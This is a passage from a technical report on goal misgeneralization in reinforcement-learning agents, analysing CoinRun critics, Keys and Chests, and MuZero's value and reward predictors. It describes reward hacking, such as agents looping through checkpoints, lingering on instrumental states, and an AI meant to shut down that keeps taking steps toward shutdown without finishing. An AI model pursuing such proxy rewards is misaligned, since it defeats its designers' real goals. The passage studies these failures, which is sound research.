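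A predictor that learns value from human choices is learning from a signal in which means and ends are already mixed up, so the case is closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization.

There is some evidence of the preference-learning version. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a learned reward function, that stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The 2026 version of their paper adds that a video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder, which suggests that the reward function conflates the means with the end. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which reported the experiments, gives a somewhat different reason why agents can exploit learned reward functions. The learned rewards matched the true ones less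 closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, so an agent could benefit from rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. A badly timed reward could also keep an agent on a ladder, and the video does not show which explanation is right.

### Keys and Chests

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closest to showing this fault in a system trained on the correct reward. Their Keys and Chests environment is a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only action that earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

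The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chests, which gained it nothing and delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying while chests remained closed. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this because keys appeared more often than rewards in training and were correlated with them.

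The agent was a policy trained with an actor-critic method, without a planner or a reward predictor, so the experiment cannot show that a reward predictor would assign reward to keys. The behaviour is also consistent with a fault in the critic. In training, a high value for each key was correct, because each one led to an open chest. A critic that carried this estimate over to the test mazes would overrate the surplus keys, and a planner using it as a value network could gather them even with a perfect reward predictor. Langosco and colleagues compared a critic's scores with and without the rewarded object only in a different environment, CoinRun. In an agent with a planner, an experimenter could separate the two faults by checking how much reward the predictor assigns to the step on which the agent picks up a key.

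### Why a planner may never leave

A planner can get stuck on a means even when each of its plans ends at the right goal. Give a planner the three-state example with M = 100, ε = 0.01 and a discount γ of 0.99. Its transition model is perfect, and its value network gives the correct values under the true reward, which are about 95 for the common state, 191 for the instrumental state and 194 for the terminal state. Only the reward predictor is wrong, with 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental state. The agent is at that state and looks two steps ahead:

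$$\text{move at once:}\quad 5 + 0.99 \times 100 + 0.99^2 \times 95.2 \approx 197.3$$

$$\text{stay, then move:}\quad 5 + 0.99 \times 5 + 0.99^2 \times 194.2 \approx 200.3$$

The planner chooses to stay and then move to the terminal state. Like TD-MPC2, it carries out only the first action before planning again. It is then in the same state with the same two scores, so it stays again and never reaches the terminal state. An agent that carried out the whole plan before planning again would have collected the 100.

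By waiting one step, the planner gains the predicted reward of the instrumental state and loses 1 − γ times the score of moving at once. In this case, any predicted reward above about 1.9 traps the planner. This threshold falls to about 1.3 with MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997. With γ = 0.9 it rises to about 10.7, so the predicted reward of 5 would no longer trap the planner. Planners that give more weight to distant rewards are more vulnerable because they lose less by waiting.

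With one step of lookahead, the predicted reward of the current state counts equally in both plans, so the correct value network determines the choice and the planner moves. With two or more steps, the planner stays, and the predicted reward needed to keep it there is the same at every such horizon. But a longer horizon adds more steps of false reward, so the best waiting plan beats moving at once by 3 points at two steps and by about 26 at ten. When the margin is narrow, a planner that samples its plans may happen to miss the waiting plan, and a single move is enough to collect the 100.

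Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many failures of hand-written reward functions to the same kind of accumulation, because people misjudge how small rewards add up. For example, an agent in a racing game may circle through checkpoints forever instead of finishing the race.

A policy that learns directly from the environment's rewards cannot pick up this fault from a reward predictor, but Dreamer's actor can. Further training should correct the fault in both Dreamer and a planner, because an agent that waits at the instrumental state records a reward of −1 at every step.

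### When the error does little harm

The error does much less harm if the agent can collect the false reward only once. Suppose a planner in Keys and Chests uses the original experiment's discount of 0.999 and a reward predictor that gives 1 for opening a chest and 0.05 for picking up a key. With one chest left to open, a surplus key is worth a detour of up to about 50 steps. The planner would collect surplus keys much as the trained policy did, but once none were left it would open the chest. Each surplus key would reduce the chest's discounted reward by at most about 5%, so five of them could reduce it by up to about 22%.

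If the predictor instead gave a reward of 0.05 on every step for each key in the inventory, the planner would keep its keys and open no chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, so it would end the reward for that key. Holding the key for one more step would gain 0.05 and lose about 0.001 for each chest still to be opened. A reward predictor could learn to respond to the inventory because the game displays it on every frame.

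A fixed time limit also reduces the harm if the transition model predicts it. The planner in the three-state example would wait until the last step on which it could still reach the terminal state, then move. It would lose 1 for every step of waiting and miss any further round trips it had time for. If the model does not predict the time limit, the planner is still waiting when the episode ends.

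Episodes that end on success make the problem worse, because reaching the goal also ends the false reward. If the three-state example stopped at the terminal state, a predicted reward of about 1.0 at the instrumental state would be enough to keep the planner there, compared with 1.9 before. In Montezuma's Revenge, completing the level likewise ends the game. Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI system whose purpose is to shut down. If its reward function gives some credit for steps towards shutting down, the system may earn the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely instead of shutting down.

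## CoinRun: a critic that values the wall and ignores the coin

Langosco and colleagues examined a critic directly in CoinRun. Their results are the clearest evidence so far that a value network trained on the correct reward can learn a proxy.

### A coin that never moved in training

CoinRun is a side-scrolling video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, each with a different layout, but in training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

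The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. It had no memory and saw one image at a time. Its actor and critic shared the layers that process the image but had separate output layers.

For the test, the experimenters put the coin at a random reachable place in the level. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, and it generally ignored the coin. Because it sometimes ran into the coin on the way, the experimenters also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin probably had some influence on its behaviour.

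Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different actor-critic algorithm, V-MPO, and an agent with memory. They averaged over 10 training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The reward was nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests the agents collected it only by accident. In the recordings published as *CoinRun videos*, the agent dodges monsters, reaches the end of the level without the coin, and earns no reward before the time limit.

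### What raises the critic's score

The coin is the only source of reward, so a critic estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take. In training levels, this estimate should be high near the end wall, because the coin is there.

To test whether the critic valued the coin or the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

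The result for the middle of a level is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, because this actor runs past coins, so a critic that correctly predicted its reward would also give a coin there little credit. At the end of the level, the correct estimate does depend on the coin. If a coin is there, a reward of 10 is a few steps away, but if not, the agent will collect nothing and the correct estimate is close to zero. The critic gave both kinds of image about the same high score.

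Averaging over many images can hide a weak response to the coin. The experimenters also computed which pixels most affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

An earlier analysis, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020), had found that coins did raise the critic's estimate. It studied an agent trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps, with the coin in its usual place, and traced the critic's output back to detectors inside the network for particular objects. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin and found that the coin generally received no positive credit. One detector had responded to coins in the usual levels, but in the modified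 levels none seemed to do so independently of the surroundings. The agent from the 2020 study also ran past moved coins.

Hilton raised two problems in a comment on that post. The agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one with moved coins, so the test images were unfamiliar in other ways too. The method also used the modified levels both to select the important detectors and to measure their effect, so it might have missed a coin detector with a weaker effect. The comparison of 950 images avoids both problems because it uses the critic's output directly, in an agent trained on the same version of the game.

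### The policy walks through the wall

The critic's proxy could be the wall itself or just being far to the right. The actor's proxy is ambiguous in the same way, because running right and running to the wall are the same behavior in every ordinary level.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned to seek what the critic scores highly. If it had, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In the episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

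"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic learned to value being at the wall instead of being at the coin. Training pushes the actor towards what the critic scores highly, but the actor learned to move right instead of to get to the wall. Both substitutes worked in training because moving right led to the wall and the wall was always next to the coin.

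The actor and critic probably learned different things because they produce different outputs. The critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and the end wall is a good clue. The actor only has to choose an action, and "right" was nearly always a good choice. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that training favoured this policy because it is simple to express in actions. No training episode could correct it, because every successful one ended at the coin and the agent never observed what lay beyond the wall.

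Langosco and colleagues point out that this mismatch could also cause goal misgeneralization in the actor even if the critic has learned the true value function. A decision-time planner does not have this particular problem because it acts directly on the evaluator's scores.

### What a planner would do with this critic

Nobody has connected this critic to a planner, so what follows is inference from its measured scores.

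In the permeable-wall case, a planner with an accurate transition model and no coin within reach would compare its plans only by the value of their final states, because all the plans have the same length and no predicted reward. The best plan would end just to the left of the wall. Once there, the planner would score staying higher than walking on at every step until time ran out, whereas the trained policy walked on.

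This prediction depends on the transition model. A model trained only on solid walls would predict that pushing against the wall leaves the agent where it is. Pushing and standing still would then score the same, and the planner might walk through the wall by accident. As in Ngo and colleagues' argument, a better transition model would make the planner reach the wrong place more reliably.

The result would also depend on the policy prior. If the planner used the trained actor to suggest actions, the prior would favour walking on while the critic favoured staying. A small search might try little besides moving right, and so follow the actor through the wall. A larger search would be more likely to compare enough plans for the critic's values to determine the action.

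With a solid wall and a moved coin, the reward predictor matters as well. Suppose that it is correct, and that the coin is k steps away, within a lookahead horizon of H. The plan that takes the coin scores

$$10 \times 0.999^{\,k-1}$$

using the discount from the experiment. A plan that runs past it scores at most 10 × 0.999^H, as long as the critic never predicts more than the 10 that a level can pay. Since k is at most H, the coin always wins. A planner with a correct reward predictor would therefore pick up coins that the trained policy ignored, provided that its search found the plan. A coin beyond the horizon would affect only the critic's estimate, on which it made no discernible difference, so the planner would have no reason to approach it.

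But the planner's reward predictor would have trained on the same levels, where every reward came next to the wall. If it divided the credit as in the corridor example, touching a coin away from the wall would score about 2 out of 10. A plan that ran past the coin to a state the critic valued at 9 would score almost 9. A planner that expected the coin to end the level would therefore avoid the coin.

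Random scoring errors could mislead a planner even before the agent reached the wall. With a discount of 0.999, each step closer to the goal should raise the value by only about 0.1%. Hilton and colleagues found a moment when their critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. It should take about 31 steps of real progress to raise the value that much. They report that such errors were too brief to affect their agent, which acted on its policy. A planner with a short horizon would score staying near the shape higher than moving on, and might stop there if the critic kept giving the spot the same score.

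### Coins in random places in 2% of the levels

The experimenters also trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. When only 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, had a randomly placed coin, agents tested on moved coins missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post estimated from its chart that this share cut the failure to about a third. Larger shares reduced it further.

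The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. He guessed that they had learned that running right was no longer enough but were not yet competent at the harder task. If so, the data that corrected the goal also made the agents somewhat less capable, at least with the amount of training they had.

A small share of levels with a moved coin can have a large effect because the two goals imply opposite rewards there. An agent that runs past the coin to the end earns nothing, and an agent that happens to hit the coin earns 10. One such level was enough in the corridor example. The CoinRun network needed many more, and it still made the mistake fairly often when 2% of levels had a moved coin.

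Shah and colleagues got a similar fix by randomizing the coin's position only within the last fifth of every training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

Neither figure is a general rule for how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze where an agent had to find cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using the corner as its proxy until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later found that agents in procedurally generated grid worlds still misgeneralized under domain randomization, the standard method of training on randomly varied levels. *CoinRun* (2023) tries a different remedy in the game of the same name, using an agent that learns several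 hypotheses about the reward.

The published measurements of these repairs assess the policy's behaviour by where the agents went. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so a policy that now seeks the coin may still have a critic that doesn't value it. The critic probably improved too, since some training episodes now reached the wall without a reward, but someone would need to check this before using the critic in a planner.

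### The missing test on planners

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have moved the coin, or any comparable goal, to test an agent that plans with a learned reward predictor or value network, such as MuZero, TD-MPC2 or Dreamer. Several studies come close to this test.

*Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) trained an agent with a learned world model on 200 levels of each of four games, including CoinRun, then tested it on the full range of levels. CoinRun's standard levels always have the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that valued the wall would have passed this test. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) evaluates how well MuZero generalizes. A low score there could reflect either a capability failure or goal misgeneralization.

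Other tests change the rules of the environment. *Tape* (2026) trained a Dreamer-style agent on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and then changed the rules. The agent solved about 3.6% of tasks, while a planner given the true rules solved 18.7%. The agent's one-step prediction error was higher under the new rules (0.15, compared with 0.12), and its error over 16 imagined steps was about four times as large as over one. The paper attributes the poor performance to prediction errors that accumulate over imagined steps, which is a fault in the transition model.

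The way researchers now test planners may partly explain the gap. As *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes, they commonly give a planner an observation of the goal and measure whether it gets there, without using any reward from the environment. *AnyGoal* (2026) extends this test by evaluating one trained model on both its original goal and goals it was not trained for. A planner given its goal has no reward predictor that could have learned the wrong goal, but its measure of distance to the goal can still be faulty, as in Singh's experiment.

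There is separate evidence that learned reward predictors pick up irrelevant features. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach for a target, and its reward predictor was trained on preferences between examples of behaviour. High speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the data, and the predictor gave extra reward for speed. The robot trained on this predictor folded its arm and spun. This is a step removed from a planner that learns from the environment's own reward, because the robot used a trained policy without planning and its rewards came from preferences.

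Value networks that choose actions directly have also failed in altered games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 modified versions of 17 Atari games, most of them simplified. One of the agents, DQN, has no separate policy and takes whichever action its value network scores highest. Every type of agent scored significantly worse on the modified games. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents used the paddle to judge where the ball was. If the opponent stands still, the agents misjudge the ball's position. This is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, because the agent misreads the situation.

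The CoinRun critic therefore remains the best direct evidence, but it comes from one game and one training algorithm. Shah and colleagues replicated the result with V-MPO, but only for the agent's behaviour, not its critic. The CoinRun critic was also never used to choose actions. A planner trained on the same levels could not have corrected the error by visiting the wall, because there was always a coin beside it.

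*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019. He suggested training a model-based agent, such as a planner that imagines outcomes, to predict the environment's rewards, and then testing whether adversarial training makes it more robust. In CoinRun, the experimenter could then move the coin and compare the reward predictor's and the value network's scores at the coin and at the bare wall, which would show which of them had learned the proxy. No one seems to have reported running Hubinger's experiment.

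## MuZero: search with a value network beyond its usual states

The CoinRun critic never chose an action, so its errors could not mislead a search. In MuZero, the value network affects every choice because the search compares moves by the scores of the states they lead to. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained MuZero agents with parts of the search replaced, as did He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) in *What model does MuZero learn?* Both studies are relevant to how accurate the learned scores remain when the search considers actions the agent seldom takes.

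### One move of the search

MuZero encodes recent observations as a hidden state, a list of numbers that becomes the root of a search tree. Its transition model then predicts the hidden states in the rest of the tree.

Each simulation adds one node to the tree. On the way down it weighs an action's average score against a bonus, as outlined earlier, and takes the action with the highest value of

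$$\bar Q(s,a) \;+\; c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from state s, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy prior gives that action. Q̄ is the action's average score so far, rescaled so that the lowest score in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The factor c starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.4 after 3,000 simulations.

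The prior appears only in the second term, the exploration bonus. An untried action has an average score of 0, so its bonus alone determines when the search first tries it. The bonus grows in proportion to the prior as the search visits other actions, so the search tries an action with a prior of 2% much later than one with a prior of 50%.

When the chosen action leads out of the tree, the value network scores the new hidden state. The search uses that result to update each node back up the path. At each one, it computes the plan score defined earlier, from that node onward, and averages it into the score of the action it took there.

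After the last simulation, the agent chooses among the root's actions by their visit counts. It samples in proportion to the counts or, at a lower temperature setting, almost always takes the most visited action. During training, the policy prior learns to predict these counts, so actions with a high prior are mostly ones that earlier searches visited often and that the agent has often taken. Training also adds random noise to the prior, but only at the root, so the search sometimes tries unlikely first moves.

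### How long the prior holds back an overrated action

A small example shows how the prior and the search budget interact. Suppose the agent has two actions. Action A has a prior of 0.98, and the value network correctly gives every state after it a value of 0.5. Action B has a prior of 0.02, and the network gives every state after it a value of 0.9, although each is worth only 0.1. There are no intermediate rewards or discounting, and the values need no rescaling.

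Under the formula, the search first tries B after about 480 simulations. From then on it always chooses B, because B's average is 0.9, and B overtakes A in visits after about 960. An agent with 50 simulations per move, MuZero's budget on Atari, never tries B. With 800, MuZero's budget in board games, the agent tries B but still visits A more often. With several thousand, it plays B. If both actions had a prior of 0.5, the search would try B on its third simulation, and B would have more visits than A after five.

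A search with a large budget chooses B only if the network overrates most of the states reached through it. Suppose the network overrates only the first of these states and correctly scores the later ones at 0.1. B's average then falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.37 over its first three visits, and the search goes back to A. Looking further ahead corrects an isolated mistake, as it did in the corridor with a correct reward predictor, but not a mistake that the later states share.

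### Breadth-first search with an exact simulator

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with MuZero's ordinary search, then replaced it with breadth-first search at test time. Breadth-first search ignores the prior and tries every action at the root, then every action from each resulting state, and so on. It gives each action the highest score found below it rather than the average, and the agent takes the action with the highest score rather than the most visits. In one version of the test, an exact simulator also replaced the learned transition model, so the value network was the only learned part in use.

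Performance dropped drastically with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the agents used the simulator or the learned model. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, there are five actions, so five simulations are enough to score each action once. An agent that took the best-scoring action did substantially worse than one that followed the prior without searching. The prior was a strong baseline, since in a related experiment, agents that trained with search but acted on the prior alone solved 85% of the puzzles, compared with 97% for full MuZero.

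This result implies that the value network was partly at fault. The search got correct future states from the simulator, which rules out an error in the transition model, and the prior did not influence the choice of action. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that knows the true values of a policy and always takes the action with the best one-step score does at least as well as that policy. MuZero's value network estimates the return the agent gets when it uses its search, and that agent did better than the prior alone. If the estimates had been right, breadth-first search would therefore have beaten the prior.

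Even small value errors could have led the agent to choose bad moves. In a simplified Sokoban that rewards only solving the puzzle, a good move brings the solution one step closer, and a bad but reversible move puts it one step further away. With the experiment's discount of 0.99, the two resulting states differ in value by about 2%. If the network overrates the worse state relative to the better one by slightly more than that, the agent makes the wrong move. A policy network does not have to represent such small differences, because it only has to learn which action the search usually favoured.

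Hamrick and colleagues infer that actions with a low probability under the prior are more likely to have high value errors, which cause trouble when breadth-first search expands those actions. They expect the same problem in sparse-reward tasks for any planner that relies on the value network without the prior, including one that samples random action sequences. Their experiment did not measure the value error of each action, so the collapse is only indirect evidence for their inference. Acting on the highest score probably contributed to the collapse, since it selects overrated states, as explained earlier in this report.

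More direct evidence comes from AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which searches with the exact rules of a game. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained it on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to compare the value network's output with the true result of every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play optimally, but its value network made many serious errors, including confidently predicting a loss in some winning positions. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training. In many positions, the policy network picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

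Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides these faults, because an agent can play perfectly with a value network that is wrong about much of the game. Tic-tac-toe is very small, and the network may learn more general rules in larger games. But the pattern matches what the Sokoban result suggests, and here the experimenters could check every position.

### More simulations in new mazes

Ordinary tree search also runs into these errors if it continues long enough. Hamrick and colleagues point out that a tree search with a fixed maximum depth converges to the breadth-first solution as the number of simulations grows without limit. With a finite number, its choices lie between those of the prior and those of breadth-first search, so more simulations make the agent rely less on the prior and more on the value network.

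They tested larger budgets in Minipacman, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pacman with a program that generates new mazes. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then played in unseen mazes that came either from the same generator or from the game's standard hand-designed layout, which differs from anything the generator produces.

With the learned transition model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and fell sharply beyond that. With the exact simulator, the gains were larger, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and reward began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the early decline to transition errors that build up over longer imagined paths. The exact simulator has no transition errors, so they attribute the later decline to errors in the value network and the prior. They regard it as the same effect as the collapse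 under breadth-first search, but milder because the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual behaviour.

With the learned model, the rank correlation between search budget and reward was −0.54 both in the unfamiliar, hand-designed maze and in new mazes from the training generator. The excess simulations were about as harmful in both kinds of maze, so the unfamiliar layout does not seem to explain the decline. In both, the search moved away from the actions the agent usually takes.

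The effects were smaller on the tasks the agents had trained for. Search with the learned model raised reward by a median of 7.4 percentage points over acting on the prior alone. With 625 simulations instead of the 10 to 50 used in training, the median was 4.7 points below the original agents. More search improved results on Sokoban and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, but worsened them on Minipacman, and the other tasks showed no clear trend. When search used the simulator instead of the learned model, reward tended to rise with the number of simulations in every task except the Atari game Hero. It more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, but part of that gain is unrealistic because the simulator contains information the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

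Planning can also help an agent in new levels. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* compares MuZero with an agent that shares its code and network architecture but learns action values without a model. Both trained on 500 levels of each of 16 games. MuZero scored higher on unseen levels and, after 30 million frames, exceeded the best earlier methods, which had trained for 200 million. Its advantage was smaller on robot-arm tasks where testing used new reward functions. Value networks can evidently generalize to new levels where the same things earn reward. This is compatible with the Minipacman results, where moderate search with a good model helped and value errors did harm only at a large search budget.

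### Predicted rewards for unlikely actions

He and colleagues examined the other learned parts of MuZero, the transition model and the reward predictor. Using different random seeds, they trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so a sequence of actions from a given state had only one correct result.

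For each sequence of h actions they added up the rewards that the environment paid and the rewards that MuZero predicted, and took the difference:

$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

This measures how well the transition model and reward predictor together score a plan. The paper calls it the value prediction error, although it does not involve the value network.

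The model predicted returns most accurately for the agent's own policy, which had collected the data, but even these predictions were not exact. Their error was close to zero over one or a few steps and grew steadily as the sequences approached the training length, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. For each state, the experimenters ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Less likely sequences had larger prediction errors in all three environments, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. He et al. suggest that the agent's behaviour had become more predictable by then, which would leave fewer examples of other behaviour.

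Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would take. A more demanding test is whether the model can accurately score good behaviour that the agent has not yet learned. The experimenters saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to score the behaviour from another. Each model was most accurate on behaviour from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when scoring later, better behaviour. The trend was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn visibly different rewards. If a model gives a good plan a low score, searching longer with that model will not find it.

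### Planning without the prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search both with its policy prior and with equal prior probabilities for all actions. They also removed the value network and scored each new node by playing random moves in the model for at most 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

| Game | Learned model without the prior | Learned model with the prior |
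|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree after training, but far below an exact model | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the prior alone |

Search with an exact model also needed more simulations without the prior, because it had to examine bad actions as well as good ones. Avoiding this extra work is the usual reason for having a prior, and more simulations can make up for its absence. With the learned model, the gap between search with and without the prior was larger than with the exact model in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and extra simulations did not close it quickly.

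He and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the prior also steers the search towards actions for which the learned model is accurate. They tested this in Cart Pole with agents trained for 2,000 steps. The sequences explored in the search had a smaller prediction error when the prior guided the search than when all actions had equal probability.

This test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal operation. A trained agent's data lack random moves, so scoring nodes by random play exposes the model's worst errors even when the prior chooses the path to the node. The complete agent, which uses its value network, did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training. The study therefore shows that the transition model and reward predictor are unreliable for unusual actions. The evidence about the value network comes instead from breadth-first search with the simulator.

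This test also cannot separate the transition model's effects from the reward predictor's. Separating them would require the substitution described earlier, in which the predictor scores the states that actually followed instead of the imagined ones.

### What training leaves undetermined

The mathematics of MuZero's training explains why its scores can be right for the agent's own behaviour and wrong elsewhere. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a model as properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment:

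$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi$$

They show that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss also minimizes an upper bound on a model's error in this sense. If Π contains every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, even if the model leaves out much of what happens there. The guarantee can fail if Π lacks the only optimal policy, even if it contains every other deterministic policy.

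Suppose an agent at a fork has always gone left and received a reward of 1. Its model correctly predicts 1 for going left but predicts 5 for going right, where there is no reward. The model is value equivalent for the always-left policy, the only one in the data, because it gives that policy the correct value. But a planner that uses the model will turn right. MuZero's data come from the current agent and its recent predecessors, which resemble one another, so most other policies are not represented in the data.

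Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can lead to the wrong value function if the transition model is stochastic, meaning that it draws the next state at random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Training draws one imagined next state from the model, separately observes one real next state, and pushes the value of the first towards the result of the second. Whichever state the model draws, the real one is the good state half of the time, so both values end up at 0.5, even with a perfect model and unlimited data.

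Voelcker and colleagues find that the loss does not have this bias when the transition model is deterministic, as in the original MuZero, so the bias does not explain the results on breadth-first search. But a later variant of MuZero uses a stochastic model. Value errors that persist with any amount of data do not necessarily mean that the network learned a proxy, since this bias comes from the form of the loss and not from a feature that correlated with reward.

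### The prior also hides errors from training

If the prior directs the search away from states that the value network misjudges, the agent seldom visits those states, and training seldom corrects the scores. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on a modified tree search for training chess engines, describes a lost position that the network initially evaluated at 0.004, close to a draw on a scale from −1 to 1. Search put it at −0.82. Ordinary prior-guided search did not enter this position when the engine played against itself, so the error would likely have persisted. The modified search seeks out such positions so that the next round of training can correct the errors.

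A single position cannot show how common this is, but it does illustrate a drawback of the prior's protection. The more reliably the prior keeps the search away from a misjudged state, the less data the agent collects there.

MuZero's search also has no direct measure of which scores are reliable. It stores an average value and a visit count for each action, and a value of 0.9 counts the same whether the agent has seen the state a thousand times or never. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) note that the standard search does not pass uncertainty from limited data up the tree, and they propose a version that does, mainly to improve exploration. The prior serves as a rough substitute, which He and colleagues describe as taking the model's uncertainty into account indirectly. This works only as long as the actions with a high prior are the well-tested ones.

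### Errors that average out and errors that do not

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) explain why MuZero plays well despite these problems. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations, to see the states predicted during search. The decoded images became blurrier the further ahead the search went, more so in the Atari games than in the board games. Predictions were also generally less accurate for games from early in training, which had become unfamiliar to the final agent.

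MuZero's value network was sometimes accurate on unfamiliar states. In Gomoku, the first player with five stones in a row wins, but MuZero's search tree often continues past that point because the search has no signal that the game is over. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the value network still predicted the correct winner for about ten moves after the end of the game.

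The search chooses actions using averaged value estimates, which can remove part of the error. In Go, the estimates along an imagined line of play were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an average over 15 or 30 of them was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the estimates stayed on the same side of the correct value. Guei and colleagues use the Go pattern to argue that MuZero's search can still converge on the best action with an inaccurate model if the average error shrinks towards zero.

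Averaging value estimates reduces error when the errors are independent, but a learned proxy's errors would not be. If 30 estimates have independent errors with a spread of 0.2, the spread of their average is about 0.04. If the network overrates all 30 states by 0.2 because they share a feature that was correlated with reward in training, the average is still 0.2 too high. Breadth-first search doesn't average out even independent errors, because it passes the highest score up the tree.

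Guei and colleagues found that more search simulations improved play in both board games and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations, though these agents had been trained with only 18 per move. They suggest that value errors from long imagined sequences eventually harmed the search, but the test does not show how much of the decline the value network caused, because the transition model was also learned.

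### Did the search pursue a wrong goal?

These results show that learned scores failed outside the agent's usual behaviour. Whether they also show goal misgeneralization depends on what the agents did when they failed.

The breadth-first test does not fit Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization as written, because the agents played the tasks they had trained on. Only the search had changed, and with it the states that the value network had to score. One could reasonably extend the definition to an evaluator that receives unfamiliar states, but it would still be unclear whether the agents capably pursued a different goal. Hamrick and colleagues report how much reward the agents earned, not where they went. A Sokoban agent that solves no puzzles may be shuffling back and forth, which is a capability failure, or systematically pushing boxes into the wrong places, which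 may reflect a wrong goal.

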